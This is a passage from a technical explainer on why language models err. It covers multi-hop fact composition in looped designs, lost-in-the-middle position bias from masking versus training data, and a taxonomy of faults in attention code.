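The looped design doesn't always work, however. According to *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped network fitted its training data perfectly but remained far from perfect on isolated facts, even though the linking entity was available before the second loop. The paper suggests this is because the second loop receives the linking entity inside a hidden vector, whereas a question about a single fact supplies it as an ordinary token.

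*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested several designs with the number of two-step examples per fact reduced from about seven to two. It also varied the training objective. Most earlier experiments had trained networks to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. The paper's own design, Baton, turns the linking entity back into a token's starting vector before the second loop. The table shows the highest and final accuracy on isolated facts for two versions of Baton.

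| Network | Answer only, highest | Answer only, end | Every token, highest | Every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, looped and DiscoLoop | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% |
| Baton-H | 100% | 96–100% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 96–100% | 78% | 14–86% |

Baton-H fails because its design uses one hidden vector to find the linking entity, but training on every token also trains that vector to predict the next word, which is the second relation. When Zhang and Chen removed only that training target, the highest accuracy rose to 81–98%, but accuracy later fell to 13% or less. Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by using a separate vector that has no target of its own.

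It is less clear why Baton-Q₀ gets worse late in training. It can still recall each fact on its own, but the second step stops working. Zhang and Chen removed the parts of the training signal that depended on which sentences happened to be in the training set. This raised average peak accuracy from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still declined after the peak.

Varying only the data and the design would miss errors caused by the training objective. Networks with the same layers and training sentences can succeed or fail depending on the objective, so a careful experiment has to hold it fixed too.

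### Evidence in the middle of a long passage

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) notes that this U-shaped pattern appeared in both open and closed models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. Researchers disagree about whether the pattern comes from the models' design or their training data.

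The argument that the design causes position bias starts with causal masking, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between. For a sequence of three tokens, each attending equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the table shows how much of the last token's vector comes from each original token.

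| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

After two layers, the first token accounts for 0.61, because half of the middle token's vector now comes from the first token. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with some limits on its parameters, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added.

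This explains an advantage for the beginning but not for the end. The last row of the table suggests a possible source for the end's advantage, the second half of the U. Real transformers add each update to the old vector, which preserves more of the last token. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) bases an exact theory on the combination of these two effects and argues that the bias exists before any training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of position encodings, which give the network each token's position, and also derives profiles that are often U-shaped.

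These theories describe how much influence a token can have, not how often the model answers correctly. Training could also strengthen or cancel the initial bias. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) explicitly does not claim that masking and added updates always produce the effect.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) present evidence that training data affects which parts of a list a model recalls best. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama network from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words. Training on the first task gave nearly perfect recall, usually starting from the beginning of the list, while training on the second favoured words at the end. When the GPT-2 networks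 learned both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped, with words in the middle recalled least.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the pattern is an adaptation to the need to use recent information and sometimes retrieve information from far back, both of which ordinary text also requires. But their results leave open that the design contributes too. The whole-list task treated all positions equally, yet the networks tended to start at the beginning. A recurrent network did the same, but T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions, did not. These networks differ in more than the direction of reading, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The Llama network recalled nearly everything after joint training, which suggests that the effect shrinks with size or depends on details of the architecture.

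The researchers then disrupted the layers in which some heads put most of their attention on the first token. Both GPT-2 networks lost the U-shape and got worse at recalling the whole list, but they could still repeat the last few words almost as well as before. The first token's large attention scores therefore seem to help these networks retrieve information from long lists, even though they can look wasted on a heat map.

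An experiment that could decide between the two explanations would vary the mask and the position of the evidence in the training data separately. It would keep the size, the text and the objective the same, and test accuracy at every position. The simplest versions of the two explanations predict:

| Tokens draw on | Evidence in training | If masking is the cause | If training demands are the cause |
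|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text only | equally often everywhere | U-shape | flat |
| Earlier text only | mostly at the two ends | U-shape | U-shape |
| Text on both sides | equally often everywhere | flat | flat |
| Text on both sides | mostly at the two ends | flat | U-shape |

The first and last rows are the most informative. Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on tiny networks that had to find a matching item among eight. When the evidence appeared equally often in every position during training, masking produced a bias towards the beginning that grew with depth, but no U-shape. When the evidence was always first or last, networks with position encodings favoured both ends, with or without the mask. Although the paper argues that masking causes position bias, these results are some of the best evidence that the full U-shape also requires a position bias in the training data.

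A larger test supports this. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned eight models that search for relevant passages, with the training evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Every model came to favor the positions where its training evidence had appeared, and training on evenly spread evidence removed most of the bias. When the evidence was beyond the 500th position, one small Qwen model had a search-quality score of 0.702 after training on late evidence and 0.407 after training on early evidence. But these were existing models that rank passages, so the result doesn't show how the bias arises when a language model first learns to answer questions.

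The pattern may also depend on the task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed instructions at five positions in files for coding agents and found no detectable U-shape, though it couldn't rule out a small one. A wrong answer about the middle of a document therefore doesn't establish position bias. A researcher can test for it by moving the same evidence to the beginning and end and checking whether the answer changes.

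### Faults in the code

A network can also give wrong answers because its code doesn't implement the intended design. The right remedy is to fix the code, but a researcher who overlooks the bug could easily blame the data or the design.

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, collected 555 faults that programmers had reported between 2021 and 2024. They classed 292 as specific to attention and sorted these into seven categories:

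| Where the fault is | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | The program lets tokens draw on text they shouldn't see |
| Queries, keys, values and heads | 21.9% | It splits the vectors wrongly between heads |
| Optimized attention code | 18.5% | The fast version doesn't support the hardware or input |
| Calculation of attention scores | 13.0% | It leaves out the division by √d |
| Position encodings | 11.6% | It gives tokens outdated positions |
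| Stored keys and values | 7.9% | It reuses old values when generating new tokens |
| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | A default setting switches off part of the design |

About 64% of these faults caused an obvious symptom such as a crash. Another 22% were silent, and 14% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. The silent ones matter most for diagnosis, because the model keeps producing answers. In one case, BERT used the wrong positions for new tokens, without warning, when it reused stored keys and values. In another, a default setting in DeBERTa disabled its special handling of relative positions, so it behaved like BERT. Anyone comparing the two designs with that setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

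The attention example about Poland shows that a masking fault can be hard to notice. Blocking "Poland" before the softmax leaves weights of 0.73 and 0.27 on the other two tokens. Removing it after the softmax instead leaves weights of 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are in the same proportion, so a heat map scaled to its highest value would look normal, but they add up to only 0.33, so the head's output is a third of the size it should be.

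Checking that the weights add up to 1 would catch this. This check is part of one of four diagnostic rules that Jahan and colleagues derived from the reports. Others check for mismatched dimensions, invalid numbers and attention to padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long. When a rule's warning sign was present, the suspected kind of fault was present 87–93% of the time, but each rule found only 27–42% of the faults in its category. The researchers tested the rules on the same faults they had used to write them, so the rules would probably do worse on new faults. The group later used these fault categories as labels for automated diagnosis in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026).

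The percentages cover only faults that people noticed and reported, so silent faults are probably underrepresented. They do not measure the share of wrong answers that coding faults cause. A researcher can test for a coding fault directly by loading the same parameters into a second, trusted implementation and comparing the hidden vectors layer by layer. The search for the fault can start at the first layer where the vectors clearly differ. If the fault was also present during training, the researcher may have to retrain the network after correcting the code.

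### From small networks to large ones

Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from the biographies at a larger scale, with 20 million people and 1 billion parameters, and cite another team's confirmation on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies partly because earlier work found that small networks trained on them store and use facts much as large models do.

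The remedy also seems to work on real documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continuing to train a model on a small collection of documents was ineffective, so it first expanded the collection with synthetic text. *DKL* (2026) trained a model on a book together with questions about its first three chapters, and answers about the other two chapters also improved. This resembles the benefit the well-covered people brought to the others.

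The 9.7% figure is a poor guide to large models, because the web describes most well-known facts in many ways. Facts that appear in only one wording should be the most vulnerable. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded more facts from rarely visited pages than it could recall, which is compatible with this. Outsiders can't check how many wordings of each fact the model saw, so other explanations remain possible.

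The two-step results are harder to transfer to real training. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks, and using names made of two tokens slowed learning but didn't prevent it. But they trained on the answer alone and supplied far more two-step examples per fact than ordinary text is likely to contain. Zhang and Chen's experiment is closer to real training in both respects, and the plain looped network failed completely in that experiment.

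Written reasoning also makes the missing second copy less important. When a model writes "John Lennon" before looking up his spouse, the name goes back in at the first layer as ordinary tokens, so the model can use the same stored fact it would use for a single-step question. Baton does something similar internally. The design flaw should therefore matter most when a model answers without writing out the steps.

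Results from small networks can at least guide the diagnosis of a large model that is too expensive to retrain. If the model can recite a fact in its original context but a probe on the name alone can't find it, adding reworded text is a sensible first remedy. If the linking entity is present in the middle layers but the model can recall the second fact only when asked directly, the shared-layer experiments suggest that the problem is in the upper layers. Patching can then test whether supplying the linking entity at an earlier layer restores the answer.
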